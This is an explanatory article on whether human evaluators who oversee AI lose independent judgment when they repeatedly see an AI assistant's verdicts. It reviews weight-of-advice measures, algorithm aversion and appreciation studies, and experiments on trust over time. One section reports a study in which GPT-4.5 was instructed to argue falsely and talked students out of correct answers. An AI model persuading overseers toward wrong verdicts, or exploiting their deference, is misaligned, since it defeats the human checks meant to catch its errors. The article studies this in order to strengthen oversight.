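# Does repeatedly taking advice from AI models erode the independent judgment of human overseers?

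## What is independent judgment, and how is advice-taking measured?

Human oversight of AI means that people check what AI systems produce and step in when something is wrong. Much of this work is rating, in which an evaluator reads a question and a model's answer, judges whether the answer is accurate and safe, and records a score. Developers use the scores to train the model or to decide whether to release it. Evaluators increasingly do this work with help from another AI model. Whether this erodes their own judgment is partly a new question, but psychologists have measured how people take advice for more than thirty years.

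An evaluator might rate answers all day with an AI assistant's verdict shown beside each one. Most of the verdicts are right, and reading them saves time. A few are wrong, such as when the assistant approves a fluent legal answer that cites an invented court case. The human evaluator is there to catch these errors. If the evaluator would have caught the invented case alone but approves the answer because the assistant did, the human check has failed.

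Independent judgment is judgment that a person forms without seeing the model's view, and whose errors do not systematically coincide with the model's. Meeting the first condition does not guarantee the second. For example, an evaluator who has read an assistant's verdicts for six months may switch it off and still approve the same bad answers the assistant would have approved.

Accuracy is therefore only part of what an overseer contributes. An evaluator who is somewhat less accurate than the assistant can still catch many of its mistakes if the two tend to be wrong about different items. An equally accurate evaluator who misses the same items as the assistant catches none. Researchers call mistakes that different judges tend to make on the same cases correlated errors. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) note in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that averaging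 several well-intentioned estimates usually improves accuracy if each estimate is independent of the others. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt point out in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity* that advisors who draw on the same database should add less information than independent ones but agree more often, and that people tend to take agreement as a reason for confidence. An evaluator who has absorbed the assistant's way of seeing things would likewise agree with it more often, and might feel more confident even though their agreement had become weaker evidence of accuracy.

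Two areas of AI safety work depend heavily on independent judgment. One is scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. Many of these methods deliberately give the overseer an AI assistant. The other is red teaming, in which a group of people looks for a system's failures before others encounter them. Red teamers are useful largely because they try things that the developers, and the developers' models, did not think of.

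### The judge-advisor system

Most of what psychologists know about advice-taking comes from one experimental design, the judge-advisor system. A "judge" gives a first answer, receives advice from an "advisor", who need not be human, and then gives a final answer. Sniezek and Buckley introduced the design in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), they wanted to fill a gap between two kinds of research. Research on group decisions had mostly studied equals who decide together, and research on individual decisions had left other people out. Neither covered a patient who listens to a doctor, or a manager who listens to staff, and then has to decide and answer for the result.

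The thesis chapter *General method* describes a typical trial. Two boxes of dots flash on a screen for 300 milliseconds. The participant marks which box held more dots by choosing a point on a horizontal bar, and the distance from the middle records confidence. An advisor's opinion then appears for two seconds ("I think it was on the RIGHT"), and the participant answers again on the same bar. Some trials end with ground-truth feedback, in which the screen shows the correct box again and leaves the other one empty. The software adjusts the difficulty throughout so that each participant's first answers are right about 71% of the time, which keeps differences in skill from distorting the confidence ratings.

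The first answer is important because it records what the person thought about the item before seeing the advice, so the experimenter can measure how much the advice changed their answer. Evaluators at work often leave no such record because they see the assistant's verdict from the start.

In many of these experiments, as Treffenstädt points out, the advisor is only a series of computer-generated numbers or answers left over from an earlier study. Treffenstädt objects that this captures little of the social side of advice. It also makes the design easy to use with AI models, since the judge sees only a line of text on a screen with either kind of advisor.

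### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice (WOA), the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the final answer covers:

WOA = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an evaluator first estimates that a model will fail 200 of 1,000 test questions, the assistant's estimate is 300, and the evaluator settles on 240. The evaluator has moved 40 of the 100 questions separating the two estimates, so the weight of advice (WOA) is 40/100 = 0.4. A value of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means that the judge adopted it fully. In most experiments the average is below 0.5. Rearranged, the formula gives the final answer as a weighted average of the advice and the first estimate, which here is 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 200 = 240.

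The average can mislead because few people may behave like it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalysed three advice-taking studies and found that answers in each clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. A mean of 0.4 could come from ten people who each moved two fifths of the way towards the advice, or from four who copied it and six who ignored it, which are very different situations for oversight.

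The formula is unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If they are nearly equal, small movements produce extreme values. With a first answer of 200 and advice of 202, a final answer of 210 gives a WOA of 5, and a final answer of 195 gives −2.5. Researchers often drop the closest cases and truncate the rest to the range from 0 to 1, but truncation gives a person who moved away from the advice the same weight of 0 as someone who ignored it. The problem is worse on the short scales common in rating work. If an evaluator rates an answer 5 out of 7 and the assistant rates it 6, the evaluator can keep the rating or move it by one point, so a weight of 0.4 is impossible.

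An experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, shows how much such choices matter. Their 69 participants played city managers who made forecasts, such as how many people would apply for a municipal grant. They received recommendations that the experimenters had fixed in advance and labelled as coming from an official "enterprise" AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Fitting one weight to all the enterprise-AI rounds gives 0.65, while computing WOA for each round and averaging, first within each participant and then across participants, gives 0.38 on the same data. The results differ because the pooled fit gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the participant's first answer. The enterprise AI has the highest weight of the three sources by one method and the lowest by the other, although the differences are too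 uncertain to support either ranking. Truncation changed no average here by more than 0.02. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, regard ratio formulas as a source of several measurement problems and propose regression weights instead. Weights from two studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers summarised them in the same way.

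No version of the measure takes the correct answer into account. If the model in the example goes on to fail 320 questions, moving from 200 to 240 cut the evaluator's error from 120 to 80. If it fails 190, the same move raised the error from 10 to 50. WOA is 0.4 in both cases. Researchers therefore need a known correct answer to distinguish learning from the worrying case, in which people move toward mistaken advice.

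Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than human advice that is equally good or worse. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. Both terms describe a preference between sources, so someone who shows algorithm appreciation may still trust the algorithm less than its track record justifies.

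### Yes-or-no judgments

Many oversight decisions, such as whether an answer passes or a request is harmful, have only two options, so the judge can't move part of the way toward the advice. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, distinguishes these choice tasks, in which the judge picks among options, from judgment tasks, in which the judge estimates a quantity. For choices, Treffenstädt reports, researchers usually count how often the final decision matches the advice. That count includes cases in which the judge had already reached the same answer alone, so it can be high even for someone who ignores the advice.

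The switch rate avoids this. It is the share of disagreements in which the person drops their first answer and takes the advice. In the formal model of *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), an expert likewise makes a decision, the AI may then recommend something that contradicts it, and the expert accepts or rejects the recommendation. In the experiment behind *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw a machine-learning model's advice only when it contradicted them. In an earlier trial with ten students, none changed an answer that the advice confirmed.

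When an evaluator and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Over-reliance is switching to the model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the model's answer when it is right. The switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the evaluator adopts the model's answer, doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose the two disagree on 100 items, the model is right on 70, and the evaluator switches on 60. The switch rate is 60% wherever the switches fall, but the evaluator ends up with 90 correct answers if all 60 are on items where the model is right, and only 30 if half of them are on items where it is wrong.

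Neither term covers items on which the evaluator and the assistant make the same mistake from the start. Evaluators don't switch their answers on these items, and experiments that show advice only after a disagreement show no advice on them. Both the evaluator and the assistant miss these errors, and if long use of the assistant makes them more common, the switch rate will not reflect the increase.

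### Four effects of advice

People who speak of AI advice "eroding" judgment may have any of four effects in mind. Each needs its own comparison.

| Effect | What changes | What researchers must compare |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the present answer | The final answer moves toward the advice on the same item | First and final answers to one item |
| Carry-over | Later judgments change, before the person sees any advice on them or after the advice has stopped | First answers to new items, from people with and without a history of advice |
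| Loss of unaided skill | The person works less well alone | Performance without advice, against earlier results or against people who never had it |
| Growing similarity | Evaluators come to resemble one another in their answers and mistakes | The spread of answers across many evaluators |

Weight of advice and the switch rate measure only how advice influences the present answer, so they can miss what people learn from advice over time. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) examined this learning in three experiments. In the first, 189 students estimated air distances between European capitals. All of them did ten rounds without advice and then twenty more, in which two of the three groups saw an earlier participant's estimate before giving their final answer. The advisors were generally better at the task than the students. By the end,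 the advised students' final answers were off by about 43% on average, against 71% for students who never had advice. Most of that advantage was already present in the advised students' first answers, which were off by 47% and were given before they saw any advice on those distances. Across all three experiments, this kind of learning accounted for at least three quarters of the benefit of advice.

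This carry-over was welcome, since the students had picked up a better sense of scale. When Schultze and colleagues gave other students the worst of 76 possible advisors, first answers did not get significantly worse, even if nobody told the students how poor the advisor was, probably because absurd distances are easy to recognise. A capable AI assistant's wrong verdict may not look absurd, so this finding does not necessarily apply to AI advice.

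Carry-over can even lower the weight of advice. Suppose that a year later the assistant's answer is again 300, but the evaluator from the earlier example starts at 290 and ends at 292. WOA has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, which looks like growing independence, even though the evaluator's unprompted view has moved almost all the way to the assistant's. Conversely, someone who adopts every correction to a list of unrelated facts has a WOA of 1 but may begin the next list exactly as before.

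Skill is also separate from weight of advice. An evaluator who reads no Finnish and adopts every score the assistant gives to Finnish answers has a very high weight of advice but no skill to lose. Another evaluator may judge each item alone first, then side with the assistant most of the time because it is usually right, and still get practice at judging. To find a loss of skill, researchers have to take the advice away and measure how well people perform without it. An experiment that supplies advice through the last round does not do this.

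A single evaluator's weight on advice cannot show how similar a group's answers are. Suppose ten evaluators give first answers spread between 100 and 200, the model advises 300, and everyone moves halfway to the advice, a weight of 0.5. Their final answers lie between 200 and 250, so the spread has halved. Now suppose all ten start at 200, and five adopt the advice while five ignore it. The average weight is again 0.5, but the evaluators, who all agreed at first, are now split into two groups 100 apart.

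## How much weight do people give a model's advice?

In experiments on advice in general, people move on average about 39% of the way from their own answer to the advisor's. Bailey and colleagues estimated this weight by pooling 346 results from 129 separate samples, with 17,296 people in total (95% confidence interval 37% to 42%). They ran their main literature search in February 2020, so this baseline predates ChatGPT. It may also be slightly too high, because the spread of results suggests that some studies with lower weights were never published.

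Whether 0.39 is too little depends on how good the advisor is. If the errors of judge and advisor are independent and neither leans in one direction, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

A judge should therefore give an equally accurate advisor's answer a weight of 0.5. If the advisor's typical error is half the judge's, the variance of the advisor's errors is a quarter of the judge's, and the weight should be 0.8. People usually give advice less weight than they should, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the advisor's.

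When Bailey and colleagues compared several predictors at once, only people's beliefs about the advisor's quality still predicted how much weight they gave the advice. People gave a weight of 0.48 to advisors whose description suggested good advice, 0.37 to those with a neutral description and 0.32 to those described as worse than the person being advised. Even this last group moved people about a third of the way toward the advice. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. Bailey and colleagues conclude that perceived accuracy matters and actual accuracy does not, but they could code actual accuracy for only 35% of the results and left it out of the combined comparison, so their evidence that actual accuracy doesn't matter is weak.

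The type of question also affected how much weight people gave advice, at least when the advisor was described neutrally. The weight was 0.35 on questions with one correct answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of a doctor. Evaluators of AI often judge tone or helpfulness, which are closer to the subjective or uncertain questions. If the same pattern holds for AI advice, an assistant will influence evaluators most on judgments that they can't check against a known answer.

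### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

For decades, researchers expected people to give algorithms even less weight than they give other people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provided the best-known evidence, from five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kind of data. In four of the studies, some participants first saw the model's forecasts next to the correct answers, some made their own forecasts and saw the correct answers, some did both and some did neither. Participants in all five studies then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, which were their own in four studies and a stranger's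 in the fifth.

Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the students and 90–97% more on the airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. The effect was not always large. In the biggest study, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to get a state exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

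Inflated expectations may be part of the reason. In that study, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed 6. They expected a human to place about 17, but humans placed 2. Seeing the errors reliably lowered confidence only in the model.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used the judge-advisor system and found the opposite preference. Within each experiment below, everyone received the same advice and only its label changed.

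| Task | Weight with "algorithm" label | Weight with human label |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the weight again, with advice from one other participant as the human version | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the matchmaking task. On average they predicted aversion.

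People who preferred an algorithm's advice still did not trust it fully. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the person 0.24. Logg and colleagues put the ideal weights at 1 and 0.5, so participants underweighted the algorithm by more than they underweighted the person. The shortfall was larger among experts. When 70 US national security professionals made forecasts, they heavily discounted advice from both sources, and they were less accurate than lay participants when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's. Most of the advice in these experiments was good, so discounting it reduced accuracy, but the same habit would help an overseer when a model is wrong.

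The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model make mistakes either preferred it or were roughly indifferent, as Logg and colleagues point out. The studies also differed in what participants could choose instead of the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any track record, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Both groups had almost the same confidence in the algorithm (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale), so attachment to their own judgment probably explains more of the gap than distrust of the algorithm.

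Timing cannot be the whole explanation. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues showed participants feedback in which the algorithm was good but imperfect, which should produce aversion. They found appreciation instead, in two preregistered studies. This may be because Dietvorst's participants had to rely entirely on either the algorithm's forecasts or their own, whereas participants in a judge-advisor system can combine the advice with their first answer. People who refuse to let an imperfect model replace them may still give its advice some weight. Most evaluators with an AI assistant can also accept part of its advice. How their reliance changes over many trials is a separate question.

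### Stated preferences and actual decisions

Later researchers asked when people like or dislike algorithms, rather than whether they do. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It sorted the results by whether people saw the AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether they thought the task called for attention to an individual's circumstances. People preferred the AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable and personal attention seemed unnecessary, and preferred humans by 0.50 in all other cases.

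Much evaluation work probably meets both conditions for appreciation. Checking a proof or a piece of code needs little personal tailoring, and evaluators have good reason to regard current models as highly capable at it. Judging whether a reply suits a grieving user doesn't meet both conditions. Because appreciation depends on perceived capability, an evaluator could also prefer a model's verdict on a topic where the model is unreliable.

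A second meta-analysis, summarized in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people who only assessed advice showed no significant preference between human and AI content, while people who had to act on it generally preferred human advice. That preference was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Evaluators must make decisions, but the consequences usually fall on someone else, which should make them more open to AI advice than a patient choosing a treatment.

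Both analyses suggest caution about what people say they prefer. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, appreciation was stronger in measures of attitude than in measures of behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked with a language model or a human advisor, or received no advice, before deciding about a donation. They viewed the language model's advice more favourably, but donation decisions did not differ among the three groups. Evaluators' praise for an assistant, or their professed scepticism, is therefore poor evidence of how much the assistant changes their scores.

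The average across studies also depends heavily on which studies and outcomes researchers combine. *Not all AI is created equal*, which covers 440 results from 76,142 people, reports an overall aversion of 0.21 standard deviations among consumers, with the most negative responses to physical forms of AI such as robots. The *Psychological Bulletin* analysis instead found stronger appreciation for robots than for intangible algorithms. This disagreement about robots matters little for text-based assistants. Neither analysis's average can be converted into a weight of advice.

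### Ignoring, copying and compromising

An average weight also hides the mix of ignoring, copying and compromising that Himmelstein and Budescu described. To measure that mix on a larger scale, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies with a "dual hurdle" model. The model treats advice-taking as two steps. A person first declines the advice, adopts it completely or compromises. Only those who compromise then settle how far to move. The average weight combines both steps:

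average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

If 10% of people adopt the advice, 60% compromise by moving halfway toward it and 30% decline it, the average weight they give it is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.4. Helmer and colleagues found that compromise was the most common response overall and complete adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied widely across studies and people, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

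The difference matters when a score decides whether something passes. Suppose ten evaluators each correctly give an answer 40 out of 100, and the assistant wrongly gives it 80. If all ten move two fifths of the way toward the assistant's score, they all end at 56. If four copy the assistant and six ignore it, the mean is also 56, but four scores are 80 and six are 40. With a pass mark of 60, all ten evaluators in the first case reject the answer, while the four who copied the assistant in the second case approve it. With a pass mark of 50, all ten in the first case wrongly approve the answer, while six in the second case still reject it.

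A second opinion is also more likely to expose the problem in the mixed group, because an evaluator who copied the assistant will probably be paired with one who ignored it, and the two will disagree. In the compromising group with the lower pass mark, a second evaluator makes the same wrong decision as the first. Managers who know only that the average weight is 0.4 cannot tell whether they need to retrain a few people who copy the assistant or to reduce its mild influence on everyone.

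### Advice from language models

Recent experiments with advice labeled as AI give weights close to the older baseline. In the city-manager experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, the average weight within participants was 0.41 for personal AI, 0.38 for enterprise AI and 0.44 for a human expert. The pooled fit gives 0.55 for both personal AI and the human expert, and 0.65 for enterprise AI. The experiment cannot rank the sources, because the estimates are uncertain and each source advised on different forecasts in a fixed order. But people neither dismissed the advice labeled as AI nor deferred to it completely. These weights are for advice presented as a label and a number, without the fluent explanation a real assistant would add.

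When participants saw recommendations from both AIs, the pooled weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. The two AIs together accounted for almost two thirds of the weight. This is reasonable if their errors are independent, but less so if both run on the same underlying model.

These weights apply only when people have seen the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri also ran ten rounds in which participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. With a four-character code, they obtained it in 51% of rounds. With a ten-character code and eight seconds to enter it, they tried in 42% of rounds and succeeded in 20%. Participants again differed widely. Across the two four-character rounds, 28 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice, 12 obtained it once and 29 obtained it both times.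 If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it in each round, the expected numbers would have been about 17, 34 and 18.

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) tested advice that a language model had actually generated. The researchers showed 87 students at the University of Osaka 30 Japanese news articles: ten written by people, ten written by GPT-2, an early language model, and ten begun by people and continued by GPT-2. Students estimated the percentage of each article that a human had written, saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or a fellow student, and answered again. They gave more weight to GPT-4's estimates than to their peers'.

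The quality of the advice hardly justified this preference. Fu and Hanaki scored accuracy as 100 minus the estimate's error in percentage points. GPT-4's advice averaged 72.1 and the students' advice 71.9, while always answering 50 would have scored 60.3. The difference between GPT-4 and the students was statistically significant, but students could not have learned of it during the task because they did not see the correct answers. Students' own scores rose from 70.3 to 73.4 with GPT-4's advice and from 71.3 to 72.7 with peer advice. Both models are now old, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current AI. The students' preference is more informative because it shows that people can favour a model's advice without evidence from the task that it is better.

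However, students did not always prefer AI advice to advice from people. In an additional experiment, Fu and Hanaki introduced advice from linguistic experts, and students relied on it more than on peer advice. They also relied on the experts more than on ChatGPT in that experiment, though less than students had relied on ChatGPT in the main experiment. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI text had changed over time.

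They also separated whether students used the advice at all from how much of it they used, much as the dual-hurdle analysis does. Students were more likely to move when the advice was further from their first answer, but those who moved covered a smaller share of the gap. These effects push the average weight in opposite directions, so it could stay the same as disagreements grow, even while more people change their answers. An evaluator may therefore be more likely to revise a score when the assistant's score is wildly wrong than when it is slightly wrong. The resulting error can also be larger even if the evaluator covers a smaller share of the gap. For example, covering 20% of a 50-point gap moves a score by 10 points, while covering 50% of a 10-point gap moves it by 5.

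## Does reliance on a model grow with repeated use?

Weight of advice measured in one short session is weak evidence of how much an evaluator will rely on an assistant after consulting it thousands of times. The evaluator might come to defer more, because the assistant is usually right and checking is tedious, or defer less after noticing errors. They might also learn when to trust it. In experiments so far, people trust language models a great deal from the start, and their trust changes little unless they find out whether the advice was right.

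### Five conversations with one assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments on how people's reliance changes with experience. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered them again. The 30 questions were hard, and an earlier test group got only 47% right.

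In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In every group, it agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so it was equally agreeable across groups. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer.

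The 123 students in the first experiment received ground-truth feedback after each conversation, while the 128 in the second received none. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used a harder test of persuasion. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

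| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student was confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When students got feedback, they relied much more on an assistant that had been right. The assistant's record made no detectable difference without feedback, as the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.

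The 67% is less reassuring than it looks because every switch was over-reliance. In two thirds of cases, students who had seen the assistant proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Only 38% of students who had the same helpful assistant but no feedback did so. Students learned from feedback how reliable the assistant had been, but this did not help them recognise its first mistake and may have made them more likely to accept it.

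Part of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer, and they were far less likely to give up a correct answer than students who were given an argument. The record still mattered, since with feedback 25% of them followed the message after a perfect record and 6% after a record of errors.

### Reliance from one conversation to the next

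Jones and colleagues tracked students' reliance over the first four conversations, counting only those in which the assistant disagreed with the student. In the first experiment, with feedback, the share of students who adopted the assistant's answer rose from 80% to 95% if the assistant was always right. It fell from 77% to 54% if the assistant was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. In the second experiment, without feedback, reliance did not change systematically in any group.

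Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it up through good experiences. Their fourth experiment mostly supports this. Reliance on an always-right model went from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the model was more often right in the first conversation than in the last. Correcting for this gives a rise from 74% to 90%, which is barely statistically significant. Reliance can therefore grow with a good record, but it starts so high that it has little room to grow.

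Students continued to rely on the assistant to some extent after seeing its errors. In the first experiment, after being shown four mistakes in a row, they still adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

Students without feedback still caught some of the assistant's errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, where they discussed questions they felt sure about, the assistant persuaded them in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting false claims did not make them warier of the assistant in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. An evaluator could likewise reject several bad verdicts on familiar topics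 and still accept the assistant's verdict on an unfamiliar one.

Even students who knew that the assistant was often wrong could not tell why. Someone had instructed the always-wrong assistant to mislead them, but students who had received feedback on it thought honest errors were about equally likely. People who oversee AI need to distinguish a model that misleads on purpose from one that lacks knowledge, because the two call for different responses.

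### Comparison with human advisors

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online each received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisor 65% of the time. The model's advantage already appeared in the first conversation, where it persuaded more than 83% of those who disagreed with it, while human advisors persuaded more than 50%.

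A good track record also increased people's reliance on the model more than on human advisors. In the last conversation, people adopted the model's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to show a difference. The human advisors were ordinary participants who had to defend an assigned answer, often one they had not chosen themselves, and they sometimes gave poor reasons for correct answers. The model wrote messages about four times as long and used far more mathematics. The comparison is therefore between a fluent model and random peers, and people might adopt an expert colleague's answers much more often.

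Each person in these experiments had only five conversations, all in one sitting, and in the first experiment the average conversation lasted just over a minute. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the only participants who received no feedback were students. Real assistants usually argue for the answer their training makes likely, not for a position a researcher assigned. The results show how people react to a new assistant's early record, but months of daily use could have quite different effects.

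### How much should one error change a person's trust?

A standard formula, the Beta-Bernoulli model, gives a benchmark for how beliefs about an advisor should change as its answers prove right or wrong:

new belief = (S × starting belief + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Here S is the strength of the starting belief, measured as the number of past cases it is worth. Suppose an evaluator expects an assistant to be right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten verdicts, eight of them right. S is then 10. After one wrong verdict, the belief should fall to 8/11, or about 73%, and after four in a row, to 8/14, or about 57%. With S at 2, the same four errors should bring it down to about 27%, and with S at 100, only to about 77%.

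Experience should therefore make trust harder to change, which is sensible as long as the assistant stays the same. But if a developer replaces the underlying model with a worse one, an evaluator who still relies on the old model's record will be too slow to notice.

The formula counts only cases in which the person learns whether the advice was right, so unchecked advice adds to neither the successes nor the failures. By this standard, it was reasonable for the students who received no feedback to leave their reliance roughly where it was, unless they had other clues to the assistant's quality. Their mistake was in how much they trusted the assistant at the start.

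Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people with this benchmark. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right and estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Their estimates moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. Participants also carried beliefs between tasks. Those who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. An evaluator who has watched an assistant check grammar well may therefore trust it too much on legal reasoning.

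In August 2026 Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the experiment's 7,200 trials in *The Belief Update Gate*. In 67.3% of trials, the reported belief did not change after feedback. Across the trials they could compare with the benchmark, the average response was 0.49 of it, but among those in which the report changed, the average was 0.95. The "half speed" average thus combines many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed, on average, by about as much as the benchmark. The 0.95 figure does not show that people learn almost perfectly, because it excludes every trial in which they appeared not to learn.

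A participant's belief can also change without the reported number changing. Suppose someone starts at 80% with S at 50 and moves the slider only in steps of five points. One success raises the belief to 80.4%, so the slider stays at 80. It takes eight successes in a row for the belief to pass 82.5%, where this person would round up to 85. The report then jumps by five points, although the eighth success raised the belief by only 0.3 points. Rounding can therefore hide learning on most trials and exaggerate it on a few. Participants may also have been tired, or have seen no reason to report a small change.

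Even so, some of the unchanged reports may reflect unchanged beliefs. Participants whose reports never changed in all 30 trials were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy at the start and no closer at the end. Everyone else narrowed a similar gap to 21 points. The feedback was about equally surprising to both groups, so a lack of contrary evidence doesn't explain the difference. But the experiment recorded only reports, so the participants who never changed theirs may have learned something they didn't express.

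### Feedback can reward the wrong advisor

Even with feedback, people may learn to prefer an advisor for a poor reason. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies with 1,351 participants, who repeatedly chose between lotteries without knowing the odds. They received advice from experienced participants and from algorithms. Some algorithms recommended the lottery with the higher average payoff, and others the lottery that paid more most of the time. Participants learned to prefer whichever advisor, human or algorithm, moved them further towards the lottery that usually paid more. What they learned often overrode their initial preference for a human or an algorithm, though the effect depended on how easily they could tell which advisor was better most of the time.

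These two kinds of advice can conflict. An option that wins $1 in nine rounds out of ten and loses $20 in the tenth is usually better than doing nothing, but it loses $1.10 per round on average. Evaluation work can have the same structure. If most items are fine, an assistant that approves almost everything will usually be right, and feedback on each item will make it look excellent. An assistant that flags more items would raise more false alarms but might catch the one dangerous answer in a hundred. Evaluators who judge the two by how often they are right will come to prefer the first, even if a single missed danger does more harm than all the false alarms.

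### Judges who drifted back

Courts provide some of the longest records of professionals using algorithmic advice. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and made release without a secured bond the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override it. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The Intercept (2020) reported that the rate of release without having to post bail, a narrower measure, initially rose by 13 points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016.

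Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing in the early 2000s. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac compared people convicted of nonviolent offences whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a recommendation to avoid jail or prison. The recommendation reduced their chance of being locked up by 6 percentage points. But judges followed it in only 44% of cases, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac take this decline as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful.

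*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, argues that the Virginia decline should calm fears of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It also calls for more studies that follow judges over time. The decline is good evidence that reliance does not always grow, but there are reasons to doubt that evaluators using a language model would behave the same way. A risk score is a number based on a few recorded facts, and it can't respond to a judge's objections. Judges also had aims that the score did not reflect. In Virginia they were more lenient towards defendants under 23, whom the formula treats as high-risk, because courts have long regarded young people as less to blame. Judges who need re-election or reappointment may also fear the publicity if someone they release commits a crime. An evaluator with a quota to meet,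 by contrast, has a reason to agree with the assistant, because agreeing is quicker.

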